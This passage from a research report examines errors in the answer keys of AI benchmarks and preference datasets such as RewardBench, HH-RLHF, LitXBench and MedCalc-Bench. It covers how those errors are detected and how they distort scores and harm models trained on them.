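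Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong reference answer, not counting questions where the choice is a matter of taste. Of all 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong reference answer or were a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the questions that weren't flagged. That 3% is more than 500 questions, so the method misses a large share of the bad ones. A simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the reference, was nearly as good, with 91.5% precision among the top 200.

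These figures depend on GPT-5.4, which judged whether each reference answer was right after reading other models' arguments for and against it. If the strong models share a misconception, GPT-5.4 may accept it too. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out shared mistakes. The method also flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-checked, graduate-level science questions. On these questions, weak models guess while strong ones may all choose the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a wrong answer key. A flag therefore justifies rereading a question but isn't enough to change its answer.

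The share of flagged questions varied widely with how the benchmark's makers had decided on the right answer:

| Questions | How the makers set the right answer | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard chat | GPT-4o's response is right and a copy with planted errors is wrong; people checked | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Software checks whether a response meets a stated constraint | 21% |
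| JudgeBench, knowledge | Copied from an older benchmark, with automated checks | 14% |
| RewardBench, chat | Older human preferences, filtered by hand | 13% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | Two language models agree | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | Experts wrote and checked it | 4% |
| GSM8K, multiple choice | Copied from the original maths problems | under 1% |

None of these benchmarks used a model to extract its answers from documents. Rules for constructing or checking the answers were the most common cause of errors. For example, the rule for the hard chat questions pairs a short correct response with a detailed one that contains a planted error, but the detailed response is sometimes better overall. Other errors came from older sources. Land and Bikel found that later benchmarks repeated mistakes from GSM8K and from MMLU-Pro, the source of JudgeBench's knowledge questions, sometimes in many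 variants of the same question.

A similar search at Stanford combined statistics with a language model that reviewed suspicious questions. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), 84% of the questions the search flagged across nine benchmarks were flawed. In one case the answer key was right, but the grading software rejected "$5.00" because the key had "$5". Correcting one benchmark moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

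### Human errors in a preference dataset

HH-RLHF is a widely used Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or harmless of two responses, so its errors don't come from extraction by models. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audited its 8,552 test pairs by checking whether each human choice fits the choices in similar conversations.

For each pair, they found the 15 most similar conversations and showed each one separately to Qwen3.5-9B as an example. They measured how much each example changed the probability that the model would pick the response people had preferred. They flagged the 450 pairs with the most unusual results and gave each to Gemini 3.1 Pro along with the similar pair that contradicted it most.

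Gemini identified 191 errors among the flagged pairs and the pairs they were compared with. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same material. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. The count depends heavily on the judge, which isn't surprising because deciding which response is better is subjective.

The 191 errors are 2.2% of the test set, but there may be many more. Gemini marked the human label as wrong in 31.5% of the flagged pairs and in 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. If Gemini were right about the random pairs, nearly a fifth of the test set would be mislabelled.

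Three other models disagreed with the human choice in about 37% of all the test pairs, but in 73% to 83% of the 191 erroneous pairs. On these pairs, a model usually scores lower if it prefers the better response. When Song and colleagues removed the 191 pairs, the overall score of a model trained on the uncorrected data rose only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.2%.

### Benchmarks that measure extraction

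The benchmarks used to estimate how well models extract data also contain errors. *LitXBench*, by Chong and Colindres (2026) of the company Radical AI, includes 1,426 measurements that one person extracted by hand from 19 papers on alloys. After other people reviewed the data, Claude and Gemini models found dozens of errors that people had missed despite reading each paper several times. A few more errors turned up during the experiments, so the researchers had to score all the models again.

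Eighteen of the papers are also in MPEA, an older dataset that people compiled. Only 87.4% of the measured values in the two datasets match, even though the comparison ignored temperature and the exact type of measurement. Chong and Colindres think most of the errors are probably in MPEA. If MPEA had been the answer key, an extraction identical to theirs would have seemed to get about one value in eight wrong. Human answers in systematic reviews cause the same problem.

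Using models to correct an answer key may also favour those models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped check the alloy data and were then among the models tested on it. When either disagreed with the key, a person could check the paper and correct the key if necessary. An error made by the annotator and both models would have stayed in the key and been scored as correct. The best two systems had overall F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.78, so a few such errors could change their order.

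An answer key can be wrong on purpose. One paper's table labels some values as strain at fracture, but a graph shows that they are strain at maximum stress. The tested models saw only the text, so the answer key uses the paper's incorrect label. A model that used the graph to give the correct label would lose points.

Goh and Mueller examined public benchmarks for extracting data into a schema and found substantial errors in every one. Many apparent model mistakes were errors in the answer key. In a set on personal information, the key records the date of an exam, 18/01/1960, as someone's date of birth. In a set on leases, a document says a five-year contract starts on 1 January 2009 but gives its end as both 31 December 2013 and 31 December 2014. The key accepts only the 2014 date, although a five-year contract would end in 2013. A set on financial news labels "assets" as a financial entity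 in one sentence but not in another with the same meaning.

Goh and Mueller don't give an error rate for these benchmarks or trace how the wrong answers arose. They were also presenting their own corrected benchmark, so they had some reason to emphasise the faults of the others. Still, the examples are easy to check, and most are clearly wrong or inconsistent.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 3% of the answers in the key are wrong and a model's mistakes are unrelated to them. A model that gets 20% of the fields wrong will appear to get about 22% wrong, while one that gets 2% wrong will appear to get about 5% wrong, and most of those apparent errors will be errors in the key. The scores would understate how much better the second model is. An accuracy of 95% may be close to the highest a model can score on the test, so researchers need to check the disputed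 fields against the documents before claiming that a model still gets one field in 20 wrong.

### Evidence of harm to later models

The two Qwen3-8B models are direct evidence that training a model on wrong answers from a pipeline that uses extraction can make it worse at the same task. The effect on other tasks was much smaller. Ye and colleagues tested both models on a set of medical exam questions and on two of the later MedCalc-Bench versions. The model trained on the recomputed answers did better on all three, but only by about 0.9 points on average. They didn't train larger models, which may react differently.

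Song and colleagues showed that human errors can also do some harm. They audited the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and found 3,873 faulty ones. They then trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on the original data and another on repaired data, using direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the response people preferred. Repairing the data raised accuracy on the uncorrected test set from 68.5% to 69.0%.

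They also tested the models on 142 pairs in which the original label had favoured the worse response. Scored against the corrected labels, the model trained on the original data was right on 69% of them, about the same as its overall score, so the faulty training pairs had done little damage. Repairing those pairs raised the score to 70.4%, or two more correct answers. They then ran the last part of training five times with each dataset. Every run with repaired data beat every run with the original data on these pairs, by 3.6 points on average.

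The harm was probably smaller than in the medical experiment for two reasons. Only 2.4% of the training pairs were identified as faulty, while more than a quarter of MedCalc-Bench's test answers were in dispute. Also, a model can learn a repeated error as a rule, but human mistakes may be less uniform than a pipeline's, so the correct pairs can outweigh them.

Researchers have trained several published models on MedCalc-Bench's original training answers, and these models may have learned some of the errors, though nobody has demonstrated this. They include versions of Llama and Qwen that scored 52.0% and 57.6% on the benchmark's original test. That test wouldn't reveal learned errors because its answers came from the same pipeline, and a model that copied the pipeline's mistakes could even score higher. Ye and colleagues didn't retest these models with corrected answers.

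A reward model, which scores other models' responses, could pass errors on to every model that developers train with it. Land and Bikel tested six reward models on the flagged questions that ask which response is better. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspected wrong answers, compared with 38% for the other five. Its training data may have included the benchmark questions, since its 40 million training pairs come from public preference datasets, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. Skywork hasn't released the training data, so Land and Bikel couldn't tell which. They also didn't test whether models trained with its scores learn the same errors.
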